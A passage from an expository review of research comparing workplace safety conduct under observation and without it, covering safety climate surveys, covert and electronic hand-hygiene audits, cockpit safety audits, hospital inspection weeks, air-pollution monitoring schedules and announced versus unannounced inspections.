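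The meta-analyses disagree on how much it matters whether the survey or the injuries came first. Clarke found a stronger link when the injuries came after the survey, but she had only six such samples and mixed individuals with groups. When Jiang and colleagues controlled for the order in their data on individuals, the correlation was about .13 closer to zero if the survey came first, a large difference given an average of −.14. The case that climate predicts later injuries is therefore reasonable for groups and weak for individuals.

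Some of the correlation may also come from what the questionnaires ask. Beus and colleagues had four raters compare 29 questionnaires with Zohar's definition of climate, and the most common item that didn't fit was a statement about how dangerous the job is. Roofers will agree that their job is dangerous and will have more injuries than office staff, however good their managers are. Questionnaires with more content outside the definition had stronger correlations with past injuries. Staff's view of management's commitment to safety, which is part of the definition, correlated at −.30 with a group's later injuries. Of the aspects they examined, it was the only one whose link with later injuries was consistent enough to generalise across settings. Climate scores were also less predictive when researchers counted injuries over longer periods, so a good score from two years ago is a poor guide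 to injuries now.

Beus and colleagues also tested whether it matters how severe an injury had to be before it counted. Some studies included only injuries that US employers must record, broadly those that need more than first aid, and others included minor cuts and slips. They report no meaningful difference, but for later injuries the uncorrected correlations were −.08 with the strict definition and −.24 with the broad one, and the strict figure rests on only two samples with 50 groups. The confidence intervals overlap because there is so little data, so severity may still matter. The test also does not account for the many injuries that workers leave unreported.

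### Hospitals, reactors and an oil platform

A more convincing test would survey staff about safety climate, then compare their answers with a later safety record from a source they don't control. Singer, Lin and colleagues came close to this in *Relationship of Safety Climate and Safety Performance in Hospitals* (2009). They used a 2004 survey of staff at 91 US hospitals and the hospitals' Medicare records for 2005. They used the records to calculate patient safety indicators, which are rates of complications that good care can often prevent, adjusted for how ill the patients were.

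Hospitals with a better overall climate had fewer of these complications. When the researchers separated the respondents by rank, the views of frontline staff predicted the complications, but those of senior managers did not.

This is some of the best survey evidence that staff below senior management see practised safety more clearly than senior managers do, but it has limits. A hospital has few senior managers, so their average score may be too unstable to predict anything. Finding a significant result for one group but not the other also does not prove that the two groups differ. Finally, the records depend on how thoroughly each hospital codes its complications.

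Managers do seem to have a rosier view in other settings. Quach, Kazis and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Climate in Nursing Homes*, surveyed staff at 56 nursing homes for US veterans. Senior managers rated both the home overall and how co-workers deal with one another over safety a third to a half of a standard deviation higher than direct-care staff did. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of half a standard deviation puts the typical manager's rating above those of about 69% of the care staff. Only 26% of those invited responded, and the researchers report no data on harm to residents, so the survey cannot show which group was right.

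One plausible reason for the gap is that managers, like the auditor beside the jamming machine, mainly see staff who know they are being watched, while frontline staff also know what happens the rest of the time.

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance in U.S. nuclear power operations* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) compared safety culture scores from a staff survey, covering 97% of the country's nuclear plants, with measures of plant performance such as unplanned shutdowns and the regulator's assessments. Sites with better scores tended to perform better over the same period, but the evidence for a link with performance a year later was more tentative.

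Nearly all plants took part, which removes the common objection that only well-run plants agree to do so. But there were only about sixty sites, and with that number a correlation has to reach roughly .25 before researchers can distinguish it from chance. Staff also usually know when the regulator is unhappy with their plant, and may rate its culture lower for that reason. This would produce a correlation within the same period even if the ratings couldn't predict later problems. Finally, the outcomes were signs of trouble rather than accidents, because serious nuclear accidents are too rare to correlate with survey scores.

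Staff on the Norwegian oil platform Snorre A filled in a safety culture questionnaire before a blowout on 28 November 2004, when gas escaped from a well and came up through the sea beneath the platform. A spark could have destroyed the platform, but the crew regained control of the well and nobody died. In *Safety Culture Assessment: A Mission Impossible?*, the sociologist Stian Antonsen (2009) compared the staff's answers with the investigators' later findings. The answers gave a favourable picture of the platform, but the investigators described extensive failures to follow procedures and assess risks. Antonsen doubts that such surveys can predict how prone an organisation is to major accidents.

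The staff may have answered honestly, since people who have normalised a shortcut, in Vaughan's sense, can believe that they work safely. A questionnaire may also draw people's attention to slips, falls and protective equipment, and so miss process safety, such as the planning of a well operation.

The investigators, however, knew that a blowout had happened. Anyone who searches a platform's files after such an event will find broken rules, but they might find about as many on a platform that had no blowout. Antonsen's comparison shows that a platform can score well and still operate dangerously. It can't show how often this happens, because he studied only one platform and chose it because something had gone wrong there.

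### Advertised values and perceived integrity

None of these studies compares what staff perceive with what the company says in public. *The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015) does so for corporate values in general. It found no relation between the values that large US companies advertise on their websites and the companies' performance. It also used an employee survey by the Great Place to Work Institute, which includes a question on whether management's actions match its words. Companies whose employees rated their managers as honest and true to their word performed better.

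The outcomes here were financial, so the result is only an analogy for safety. Success might also make employees think better of their managers. Still, there is reason to expect something similar for safety statements. Almost every large company advertises values of some kind, so the statements alone don't show which companies mean them, but employees can compare a statement with what happened the last time it was expensive to keep.

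### Attempts to raise the score

If climate causes safe conduct, a programme that improves the climate should improve conduct too. In executive walk rounds, a popular hospital programme, a senior manager visits a ward, declares that patient safety is a priority and asks staff what might cause harm. *The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes* (Thomas, Sexton and colleagues, 2005) reports a randomised trial of the programme at a 711-bed hospital in Texas.

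The researchers randomly assigned 11 clinical units to receive walk rounds and 12 to carry on as usual. An executive visited each of the 11 units three times, about four weeks apart, and asked about topics such as recent near misses. The visits revealed 12 recurring problems, including illegible medication orders and beds with faulty wheel locks, and the hospital dealt with eight of them before the second survey.

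Nurses in the walk-round units then rated the safety climate 78.3 out of 100 on average, and nurses in the other units rated it 77.9. A difference that small could easily arise by chance (p = 0.854). The trial found no effect for other staff either.

Thomas and colleagues nevertheless conclude that walk rounds have a positive effect on the nurses who take part, because nurses in the walk-round units who remembered attending scored 81.0, compared with 74.9 for nurses in the other units who had not attended. But nobody had assigned nurses to attend. The visits took place by day, so night nurses mostly missed them, and others were too busy or chose not to come. Day nurses with time to talk to an executive may have had a better opinion of the hospital to begin with. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias but give it too little weight in their conclusion.

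That comparison is flawed, but the answers to individual statements are still informative. Among the nurses who met an executive, 81% agreed that leadership was driving the hospital to be centred on safety, against 64% of those who did not. The two groups barely differed on whether personnel frequently disregard rules or guidelines, with 33% and 34% agreeing. The trial collected no data on errors or harm to patients.

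Surveying staff might improve safety if managers discuss the results with them. Bethune, Ball and colleagues (2023), in *How Safety Culture Surveys Influence the Quality and Safety of Healthcare Organisations*, followed 15 English health and care units that did this and repeated the survey 12 to 18 months later. Scores changed little. Four of 42 comparisons were statistically significant at the usual threshold, about two more than chance alone would produce, and one of the four was a change for the worse.

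In interviews, however, staff said that the discussions had given them a safe place to raise problems, and several practices had introduced better handovers or more regular meetings. The questionnaire may have missed improvements, or the interviewees may have been generous about a project they had taken part in. Because the study had no comparison group, it is not possible to tell which explanation is right. Bethune and colleagues also describe mixed evidence on whether better scores bring better care. In one study both improved, but in others scores rose without a change in patients' outcomes, or outcomes improved while scores stayed the same.

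The evidence is thinner still for programmes that aim to change safety culture as a whole. Dyreborg and colleagues (2022) reviewed research on interventions to prevent accidents at work. *Building bridges between safety culture science and practice* (Steijn, van der Beek and Groeneweg, 2024) reports that no study of safety culture as a means of reducing accidents met the review's criteria, although these admitted several designs less strict than a randomised trial. The reviewers instead looked at attempts to improve safety climate and norms. They found that the research methods were often poor, and that it was unclear how the steps in these programmes were supposed to reduce injuries.

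Hardly anyone has tested culture programmes properly, so an empty result of this kind does not show that they fail. Steijn and colleagues' own interviews suggest why testing is rare. They spoke to six Dutch consultants who run such programmes and five scientists who study safety culture, and none of the eleven described measuring the effects afterwards. Some clients did not ask for a follow-up measurement or did not want to pay for one. The consultants relied mainly on their own impressions and on whether the client saw the change as an improvement.

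## The same people observed openly and covertly

Researchers have measured the observation gap most often in hospitals, by comparing open and covert counts of hand hygiene. Nobody there disputes that staff should clean their hands. The World Health Organization lists five occasions for doing so: before touching a patient, before a clean or sterile procedure, after a risk of contact with body fluids, after touching a patient, and after touching the patient's surroundings. Compliance is the share of these occasions, called opportunities, on which staff clean their hands. A few months of observation yield thousands of opportunities, and dispensers of alcohol rub can record each use when no observer is there.

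### Open and covert observers in one hospital

*Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compared open and covert observation over 15 months at a large teaching hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. The 38 open observers were mostly nurses, and the 93 covert observers were mostly medical students, who watched staff during their own ordinary training on the wards. Both groups took nearly the same course and passed the same test on filmed scenes. The students also learned to memorise what they saw as a short code and to write it down after no more than two or three opportunities for hand hygiene. For example, "14R" meant that someone had used hand rub (R) after touching one patient (4) and before touching the next (1).

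Compliance was 81% in the open observations and 59% in the covert ones, but the open and covert observers might have watched different kinds of staff in different places. Where possible, Wu and colleagues therefore paired each open observation with a covert one of the same occupation, department, location and time of day. They did not match individuals, so a pair could involve two different nurses on similar wards.

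This gave 3,047 pairs. In 1,047 of them only the openly observed person cleaned their hands, and in 327 only the covertly observed person did. The difference of 720 pairs is about 24% of the total, so the observation gap is about 24 percentage points.

| Group | Pairs | Open | Covert | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 3,047 | 78% | 55% | 24 |
| Nurses | 2,105 | 84% | 54% | 30 |
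| Physicians | 619 | 68% | 57% | 11 |
| Intensive care | 880 | 81% | 69% | 11 |
| Wards | 2,034 | 78% | 50% | 28 |
| Outpatient clinics | 133 | 65% | 24% | 41 |

The open audit overstated compliance by different amounts in different groups, so it could not be relied on to rank them. Nurses were 16 points ahead of physicians when observed openly and 3 points behind when observed covertly. The 3-point difference could easily be due to chance, so the data do not show that physicians were better. Intensive care and the ordinary wards had almost the same compliance in the open audit but were 19 points apart in the covert one.

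Such errors can misdirect a hospital's efforts. This hospital recruited the medical students as part of a campaign to improve the students' own hand hygiene, after finding that doctors had the lowest compliance of any group. Nurses needed a campaign just as much, according to the covert figures.

Some of the change in ranking may come from the observers. Nurses did most of the open observation and future doctors did most of the covert observation, and each group may have been lenient towards its own profession. Students on a ward round could also see the physicians' hands clearly, but could have missed a nurse who used the dispenser by the door. Wu and colleagues did not test for these effects. They cite an earlier study by Kovacs-Litman and colleagues that found a similar pattern, with gaps of 19 points for physicians and 41 for nurses.

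Two problems with the covert observations probably inflate the gap, but it is hard to see how they could account for all of it. First, the students are likely to have missed or forgotten some of the times staff cleaned their hands, because the pass mark in the observers' test was 80%. But the open observers had to reach the same mark, and if staff really cleaned their hands at 78% of the covertly observed opportunities, the students must have overlooked about 30% of the times they did so. Second, the hospital paid the students $0.30 for each opportunity they reported, which gave them a reason to observe at busy times, when compliance tends to be lower.

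Zand, Sanaei and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of overtly and covertly observed hand antisepsis adherence*, found no overall gap in nine intensive care units in Shiraz, Iran. Compliance was 58.4% when infection control staff introduced themselves and observed openly, and 60.3% when nurses on the units recorded their colleagues covertly. Zand and colleagues suggest that staff were used to being observed or had detected the covert observers. Another possibility is that the nurses scored their colleagues generously. The samples also differed: nurses accounted for 74% of the open observations but only 49% of the covert ones. Although the overall rates were similar, nurses had the highest compliance in open observation and physicians had the highest in covert observation.

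Zand and colleagues conclude that either method is suitable. That may be true for the overall rate in their units, but it is risky to assume elsewhere, because the earlier studies that Wu and colleagues cite found gaps of 7 to 34 points.

### Dispensers and sensors

Wu and colleagues note that gaps tend to be larger when researchers compare open audits with electronic records instead of covert observations. They suggest that anyone's presence, even a covert observer's, may raise compliance. If so, the 55% recorded covertly in Kaohsiung is too high.

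A study in São Paulo supports this suspicion. In *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, Casaroto, Generoso and colleagues (2022) fitted two intensive care rooms with electronic dispensers and an infrared camera. Software detected from the images when staff touched the patient or the equipment, so the system could count opportunities for hand hygiene as well as uses of the dispenser. For up to 15 minutes a day, an off-duty physician also stood in the unit and recorded compliance. When asked what they were doing, these physicians said they were looking for problems that needed correction, and as far as they knew, the staff never found out about the audit.

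The physicians recorded compliance of 64.7%. The electronic system recorded 70.6% while they were present and 40.3% when they were not. The system's two figures differ by 30 percentage points, and neither relies on anyone's memory. The staff apparently didn't know that anyone was checking their hands, so the presence of a senior colleague may have been enough to raise compliance. The comparison is imperfect because the 40.3% covers all hours, day and night, the equipment often failed while the researchers were setting it up, and two rooms are a small sample.

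Dispensers can also show where and when the effect occurs. In *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, Srigley, Furness and colleagues (2014) used a system that tracked both the dispensers and the hospital's auditors in two units. Staff used dispensers within an auditor's sight 3.75 times an hour, and those out of sight 1.48 times an hour. The rate was 1.50 in the few minutes before the auditors arrived, so the difference was not due to auditors arriving at busy moments. Use increased in the hallways but did not change significantly inside patients' rooms, where much of the contact with patients takes place.

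In *Out of sight, out of mind*, Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues (2020) studied how long the effect lasts on two transplant wards in Toronto. While an auditor was present, staff in the nearest room cleaned their hands about 2.5 times as often as usual (9.86 times an hour instead of 3.98). The effect was weaker further away and did not last beyond the first hour after the auditor left.

*Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* (Rahe, Exner and Kruse, 2026) found an even faster return to normal in a German hospital. The hospital had promoted hand hygiene for years with training, reminders, audits and feedback, and gave its intensive care staff extra training just before the study. A student openly observed two rooms on ten weekday mornings, from 6:30 to 9:00. Wi-Fi dispensers recorded every use on those mornings and on mornings without an observer. Use rose as soon as observation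 began and fell back to its usual level as soon as it ended. In terms of the compliance model, observation changed the chance of detection without changing the value staff placed on cleaning their hands.

The student recorded compliance of 70%, from which Rahe and colleagues estimate that compliance without an observer was about 53%. Their dispensers could not count opportunities, so they had to scale the observed figure:

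unobserved compliance ≈ observed compliance × (uses without observer ÷ uses with observer)

They report that dispenser use fell by 24% without the observer, which would reduce compliance from 70% to about 53%. But they also report averages of 3.9 uses per patient per hour with the observer and 2.6 without, a fall of one third, which would reduce compliance to about 47%. For the hour from 7:00 to 8:00, which they had chosen in advance for their main test, they report a fall from 2.56 to 1.37 uses. If observed compliance in that hour was also 70%, unobserved compliance would be about 37%. They do not explain the discrepancy, so 53% seems to be near the top of the plausible range.

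The calculation also assumes that patients needed the same amount of care on both kinds of morning, and that every extra dispenser use came when the rules required it. If staff cleaned their hands unnecessarily to impress the student, the formula would underestimate unobserved compliance. Staff also knew the dispensers were electronic, which may have raised use a little at all times.

Staff cleaned their hands less often when unobserved, but apparently used about as much rub each time (2.81 millilitres, compared with 2.91 when observed). Rahe and colleagues add that a well-known hygiene specialist had recorded compliance of 80–85% in the same unit over the years, compared with the student's 70%. They attribute the difference to the specialist's authority. This is plausible, but the two observed at different times, so other things may have changed.

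Errors of this size matter when hospitals use open audits to report their performance. Casaroto and colleagues cite a 2009 project led by the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. The hospitals reported 85% compliance from direct observation, but more accurate methods gave 48%. Tartari, Bellissimo-Rodrigues and colleagues (2024) report in *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* that direct observation is still widely regarded as the "gold standard". One reason is that an observer can assess all five occasions, whereas electronic systems often confuse some of them, and few studies have checked how accurate the systems are.

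### An observer who cannot punish

Covert observation can damage trust if staff discover it. *Baseline Characteristics of a Cluster Randomized Controlled Trial Targeting Hand Hygiene* describes a trial in Burkina Faso and Mali whose researchers discussed covert observation at length with authorities and health workers before using it. Aviation has instead kept the observer in plain view but removed the threat of punishment.

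Airlines have long used line checks, in which an evaluator grades pilots on a normal flight. Pilots who do badly can lose their qualification, so they have a strong reason to follow procedures that day. In 1994 Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether pilots applied its new teamwork training on ordinary flights, but its managers doubted that line checks would show this. The airline worked with researchers at the University of Texas to develop a forerunner of the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA).

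In such an audit, trained observers sit in the cockpit's spare seat during scheduled flights and record the crew's errors and how the crew handles them. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003) developed the method and describe its safeguards in *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*. Most observers are ordinary pilots from the same airline. They do not record names, dates or flight numbers, and any crew may refuse to be observed. Management and the pilots' union sign an agreement that nobody will use the data to discipline pilots. After more than 2,200 flights, the developers knew of no pilot who had been punished for something an observer saw. They warn that the audit becomes just "an elaborate line check" without the pilots' trust.

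*Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports results from more than 20,000 of these observations at over 70 airlines. On 49% of flights, the observer recorded at least one intentional breach of procedure, such as doing a checklist from memory or leaving out a required altitude call. Some crews discussed breaking a procedure while the observer sat behind them.

Pilots apparently fly differently during line checks. *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, states that pilots' shortcuts are "rarely seen in a line check", and warns of "angel" performance if pilots think management is spying on them. It also advises airlines to wait at least a year after a major accident before observing pilots, who will be too sensitive to observation until then. Darby's *Drawing the Line* (2012) describes an audit at IranAir that found errors on 94% of flights.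 The airline's experts said that line checks put pilots under pressure "to fake qualification and capability".

None of these sources gives an error rate for line checks, so we can't calculate from them how much the promise of no penalty changes what observers see. Several of the people making the comparison also have an interest in it. James Klinect, for example, runs The LOSA Collaborative, a company that helps airlines carry out the audits. A fair test would randomly assign flights on the same routes to a line check or an audit, and have observers use the same form for both.

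The audit doesn't measure unobserved conduct either. The LOSA Collaborative's *What makes LOSA different from other observational methods?* claims only that observation by peers is "one step closer" to it. If pilots still behave somewhat better in front of a colleague, 49% is an underestimate. But the figure depends on how observers judge crews' intentions. Klinect acknowledges that observers can't read a pilot's mind, so they rely on signs such as a crew missing the same call four or five times. Joseph and Moulin (2005), in *State of the Art LOSA*, a review for the French civil aviation authority, object that observers often can't classify an error reliably without asking the pilot what happened. A missed radio phrase could be a slip, a gap in knowledge or a deliberate shortcut.

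These audits help address one weakness of the survey research, which is that most workers reported their own behaviour. In *The link between safety attitudes and observed performance in flight operations*, pilots answered questions about their airline's safety culture, and trained observers recorded how the same crews flew. Crews with a better opinion of the safety culture committed fewer violations and caught more of their errors. But the pilots could see the observer, so this is evidence of a link only between their opinion of the safety culture and how they fly when openly observed.

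### What an observation gap can reveal

An observer may remind staff of a rule they would otherwise forget, so a large gap does not by itself show that they care about the rule only when someone might catch them. A nurse who fully believes in clean hands can overlook the dispenser on a busy morning and remember it when she sees the auditor. Rahe and colleagues come close to blaming the fear of being caught when they argue that staff knew exactly what to do and refrained from it when unobserved.

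Some evidence suggests that reminders affect compliance. Tartari and colleagues describe a trial of an electronic system that gave staff feedback on their hand hygiene. Compliance rose by as much as 104.5%, then fell to its original level or below when the feedback stopped. This resembles what happens when an auditor arrives and leaves, although no auditor was involved.

Other evidence suggests that observers do more than remind staff to clean their hands. In São Paulo, a red light was designed to flash above the bed if staff approached without cleaning their hands, with or without an observer present, but compliance still fell by 30 points when the observer was absent. However, the light only worked for staff who wore an electronic badge, and Casaroto and colleagues could not show that staff always wore one. The German specialist's higher figures also fit concern about status better than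 forgetfulness, since a student with a checklist should be just as good a reminder.

Anyone who wants to judge the staff's sincerity or close the gap needs to know which explanation is right. A permanent reminder may help people who forget, but it will do less for people who have decided that the rule isn't worth the time.

Counting how often staff clean their hands also does not measure how well they do it. Tartari and colleagues cite a study at the University Hospital Basel in which staff cleaned their hands at 93.2% of opportunities but followed the recommended six-step technique at only 8.5%.

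The hardest question is whether a gap in hand hygiene is evidence about rare and serious decisions, such as whether to shut down a plant. Cleaning one's hands is a habit that takes seconds, and a single lapse usually does no visible harm. A shutdown is expensive, several people discuss it, and it leaves records. Tartari and colleagues say that the Hawthorne effect depends on the number of opportunities, the initial level of compliance, and the ease of complying. By that reasoning, the gap should be smaller for a shutdown, because a company can't cheaply shut down a plant just to impress an observer. But the cost gives managers a much stronger reason to break the rule when they expect nobody to find out.

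The cockpit audits partly link minor lapses to serious ones. Werfelman reports that crews with no intentional breaches made an average of 2.1 unintentional errors per flight, compared with 7.5 for crews with two or more breaches. The flights had about the same number of external difficulties, such as bad weather, so harder conditions are unlikely to explain the difference. However, an observer who had noticed one breach may have looked harder for other errors.

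The audits also found that on 4% of flights, the aircraft was too fast, too slow, descending too quickly or off course shortly before landing. Crews broke off only 3% of these approaches and landed from the rest, and in 10% of cases the aircraft touched down too early, too late or well off the centreline. The crews chose to land in front of an observer, so people can depart from safe practice openly even when the consequences could be serious.

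## Inspections and monitoring schedules as experiments

A nurse who notices an observer can use the hand-sanitiser dispenser within seconds, but a hospital or factory has more ways to react to an inspector, such as changing the rota or postponing risky work. To measure that reaction, researchers need to know what the organisation would have done without the inspection, which they can't reliably infer from ordinary inspection records.

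Suppose a regulator sends an inspector to the packaging plant because two operators hurt their hands in one month. Two injuries in a month is unusual, so the next month will probably be better even if nobody changes anything, and a researcher could wrongly credit the inspector. Comparing plants can also mislead, since the plants with the most inspections may have the most injuries simply because regulators inspect dangerous plants more often.

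Both problems disappear if the timing of inspections has nothing to do with the plant's condition. If inspectors come on dates set by lottery or a fixed calendar, inspected weeks and other weeks will on average have the same mix of staff, orders and hazards, so a difference between them that is too large to be chance is an effect of the inspection. Researchers also need a measure that continues after the inspector leaves and that the organisation doesn't control, such as death records or satellite images.

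### Hospitals during inspection weeks

The Joint Commission inspects the US hospitals it accredits every 18 to 36 months, without warning. Miller's *Under Scrutiny* describes teams of inspectors who look at everything from hand-washing to medication and note-keeping. A hospital that does badly can lose its accreditation and, in extreme cases, may have to close.

Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena (2017) used Medicare records to study inspections at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. They compared patients admitted during an inspection week with patients admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before or after. Of the patients admitted during an inspection week, 7.03% died within 30 days of admission, compared with 7.21% of the others.

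After adjusting for differences between the patients, the researchers estimated a fall of 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). If the inspections caused the fall, they prevented about 290 deaths among the 244,787 patients admitted in inspection weeks, though the interval runs from about 25 to 540. The researchers also shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, and the real fall was larger than 99.5% of the resulting changes. Hospitals admitted similar numbers and kinds of patients in both periods, so they do not seem to have turned away the sickest people during inspections.

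The death rate fell more in major teaching hospitals, from 6.41% to 5.93%. The adjusted fall was 0.38 percentage points, but its confidence interval (0.03 to 0.74) overlaps with the interval for all hospitals, so teaching hospitals may not really have reacted more strongly.

Nobody knows what staff did differently. If they had mainly followed the inspectors' checklist more closely, infections should have fallen, but the researchers found no significant change in infections or the other complications they counted. Miller reports that the researchers suspect doctors were more vigilant in general, and Jena adds that fewer distractions might help. An outside commentator in The Rheumatologist gives the example of checking prescriptions before patients go home. Hospitals may also have kept more senior doctors on the wards that week, but this is a guess.

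The Joint Commission replied that hospitals should find out what they do differently in inspection weeks and do it all year (quoted in *Patient mortality drops during inspections*, Becker's Hospital Review). That is good advice if deaths fall because of something like checking prescriptions. But if hospitals get through the week by postponing meetings, training and repairs, they can't keep it up for long.

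Death rates have an advantage over counts of hand hygiene because staff can't fake a lower death rate for inspectors. But a lower death rate during inspections does not show that anybody broke a rule in the other weeks. A hospital could follow every procedure all year and still do slightly better when everyone is working as hard as they can.

### Air monitors with a published timetable

Hospital inspections are unannounced, but American counties know in advance which days many of their air pollution monitors will run. The Clean Air Act limits fine particles in outdoor air. A county that exceeds the limits faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal highway money. A 1993 estimate put the cost of a monitor at about $41,000 a year if it ran daily and $21,000 if it ran one day in six, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites run theirs one day in six. The EPA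 publishes the calendar a year ahead.

This timetable is nearly as good as choosing the monitored days at random. A six-day cycle falls equally often on each day of the week, and neither the weather nor ordinary business follows a six-day pattern. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, compared monitored and unmonitored days using a NASA satellite that estimates the particles in the air from how they scatter and absorb sunlight. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 every morning, whether or not the monitor on the ground is running.

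The air around 1,193 sites with a one-day-in-six monitoring schedule contained 1.6% more particles on unmonitored days, which is about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Zou then looked at places and times where local people had more reason, or no reason, to care about the monitoring schedule.

| Sites | Extra particles on unmonitored days |
|---|---|
| Monitored one day in six | 1.6% |
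| The same, after a month above the annual limit | Over 7% |
| Monitored one day in three | Under 0.3%, possibly zero |
| Monitored every day, compared by the six-day calendar | None detected |
| One day in six, for pollutants without a legal limit | None detected |
| One day in six, before the monitor closed | 2.1% |
| The same places, after the monitor closed | None detected |

The gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days appears only where a reading could get the county into trouble, and it disappears when the monitor closes. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for this. When monitors closed, pollution rose on the days when they would have run and hardly changed on the others. So polluters seem to have cut back on monitored days without making up for it later, and the unmonitored level seems to have been the normal one.

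Whoever cut back on pollution probably cut by much more than the 1.6% average, because the satellite measures all the air above a square 10 kilometres wide, including pollution blown in from elsewhere. The gap also biases the official record. If ground-level pollution follows the satellite's measure, a monitor that runs only on the cleaner days understates the true average by about 1.3%, and by about 5.5% when the gap is 7%. That could matter to a county just below the limit.

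It is less clear who was responsible. The EPA judges counties rather than individual factories, and factories seldom see last month's readings, so Zou suspects that local governments play a part. Cities were about 10% more likely to issue an air quality warning on a monitored day. These warnings ask residents to drive less and save energy, but the monitoring schedule affected only about 100 of the 6,232 he studied. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product plants, which run at about 60% of capacity and can easily move work from one day to another. These correlations don't directly show that plant managers consulted the monitoring schedule.

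Some agencies may even switch off their air pollution monitors. State and local governments run the monitors that determine whether they comply with federal standards, and the EPA usually lets each monitor miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings in a quarter. In September 2013, officials closed two of three access lanes to the George Washington Bridge in New Jersey as political revenge, causing days of traffic jams. A monitor on the roof of a fire station in nearby Jersey City recorded nothing for 13 days around that time, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA attributed the gap to an equipment fault.

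In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) found that the same monitor normally produced 88% of its scheduled readings, but that the share was 28 percentage points lower on the 21 days when the city issued an alert for expected pollution. They then tested 1,359 monitors across the country by comparing their output on real alert days and on randomly chosen dates, and found clusters of monitors with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. Using estimates from nearby monitors and satellite data, they also found that the days missing from these monitors' records were polluted more often than the recorded days.

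EPA officials told the researchers that agencies may have an innocent reason for taking monitors offline, which is to do maintenance before a pollution episode. The alerts can't rule this out because their timing, unlike that of the six-day calendar, isn't arbitrary. Mu and colleagues reply that suspicious monitors were more common in counties that already exceeded the limits, but those counties probably issue more alerts, which would make a pattern easier to detect there. The official record leaves out some of the worst days whatever the motive. The evidence is good enough to justify asking the 14 areas for their maintenance logs, but it does not prove that anyone cheated.

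### Does notice matter?

An unannounced inspection gives staff no time to prepare, but they still know the inspector is there once the visit begins. The fall in hospital deaths happened during such visits. To isolate the effect of advance notice, a researcher has to send the same inspectors to some places with a warning and to others without one.

*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) randomly assigned 23 Danish public hospitals to announced or unannounced inspections. Every hospital received the date of a closing meeting with the inspectors, so all of them expected the inspection two days before that meeting. The inspectors came when expected at 11 hospitals and about three months early at the other 12. They rated each department they visited on 113 indicators.

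Hospitals warned of their inspection fully met the standard in 96.4% of the main ratings, compared with 95.9% for hospitals that were not warned. The overall estimated difference was 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. This counts against the idea that Danish hospitals were hiding many problems by preparing for inspections.

But the trial tested advance notice under conditions where it was least likely to matter. The organisers had agreed that the results would stay private and would not affect accreditation, so the penalty in the compliance model was close to zero and hospitals with a warning had little reason to prepare. The confidence interval also includes the possibility that hospitals without a warning did 2.5 points worse, which would be a large difference when only about 4% of ratings fell short.

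An earlier Australian pilot, which Ehlers and colleagues cite, suggested that more organisations would fail if inspectors came at short notice. Australia has required short-notice assessments in its hospitals since July 2023. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* (Scanlan, Flenady and colleagues, 2026) lists the tactics that such visits are meant to prevent, including putting the most compliant staff on duty and steering inspectors away from weak areas. The researchers' own study will follow one health service for 12 months before its first short-notice assessment and six months after it. Without a comparison group, it will be hard to separate the effect of the new system from anything else that changes in the same period.

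Drug manufacturers have more to lose than the Danish hospitals did, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a plant's products out of the American market. The FDA has almost always inspected American drug plants without warning, but it used to give most foreign plants up to 12 weeks' notice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has criticised this advance notice for years. In GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022), several FDA investigators said that notice made it harder to see how a plant operates day to day. They also worried about the accuracy of what they were told, because the plant often supplied the translator.

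The FDA has since increased the share of its inspections that are unannounced in India and China, the two foreign countries where it carries out the most inspections. Miller and Zeta report in *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise* that its Indian office made 47% of its 139 inspections without notice in the 2025 fiscal year, and 87% of 76 in the first part of 2026. In China the share rose from 19% of 192 inspections to 61% of 114. These figures don't cover what the unannounced inspections found.

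When the FDA announced the expansion in May 2025, it said it had found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign firms received advance notice. This compares different plants in different countries, so it is weak evidence about the effect of notice. It also seems to conflict with an earlier GAO finding, reported in DCAT's *FDA & Foreign Mfg Inspections*, that inspectors found similar levels of deficiencies in foreign and domestic plants. Both may be true, because GAO looked only at drug plants, while the FDA's announcement also covered food and other medical products.

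None of these figures is a sound comparison of what inspectors find with and without notice. Citeline's *US FDA Takes A Scientific Look At Hot-Button Issue* describes the FDA's plan for a controlled comparison of announced and unannounced inspections. The first phase began in India in March 2022, and GAO received the agency's evaluation of that phase, dated April 2023. In January 2025 the FDA was still evaluating interim results, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged*.

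Announced and unannounced inspections in India are also getting harder to compare fairly. If 87% of 76 inspections were unannounced, only about ten were announced. If the FDA gives notice only to plants it already trusts, those ten plants will look better than the rest for reasons unrelated to notice.

### Checks that change later conduct

The fall in hospital deaths did not last long after the inspectors left, and staff similarly went back to using less hand rub once an auditor had gone. Some workplace inspections, however, appear to have effects that last for years.

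California's workplace safety regulator chose some of its inspections in high-hazard industries at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) matched each of 409 randomly inspected workplaces with a similar one that had been eligible for a random inspection but did not get one. In the four years after an inspection, inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injury claims than the others, and their injuries cost 26% less. The researchers found no sign that the inspections led to job losses or put firms out of business.

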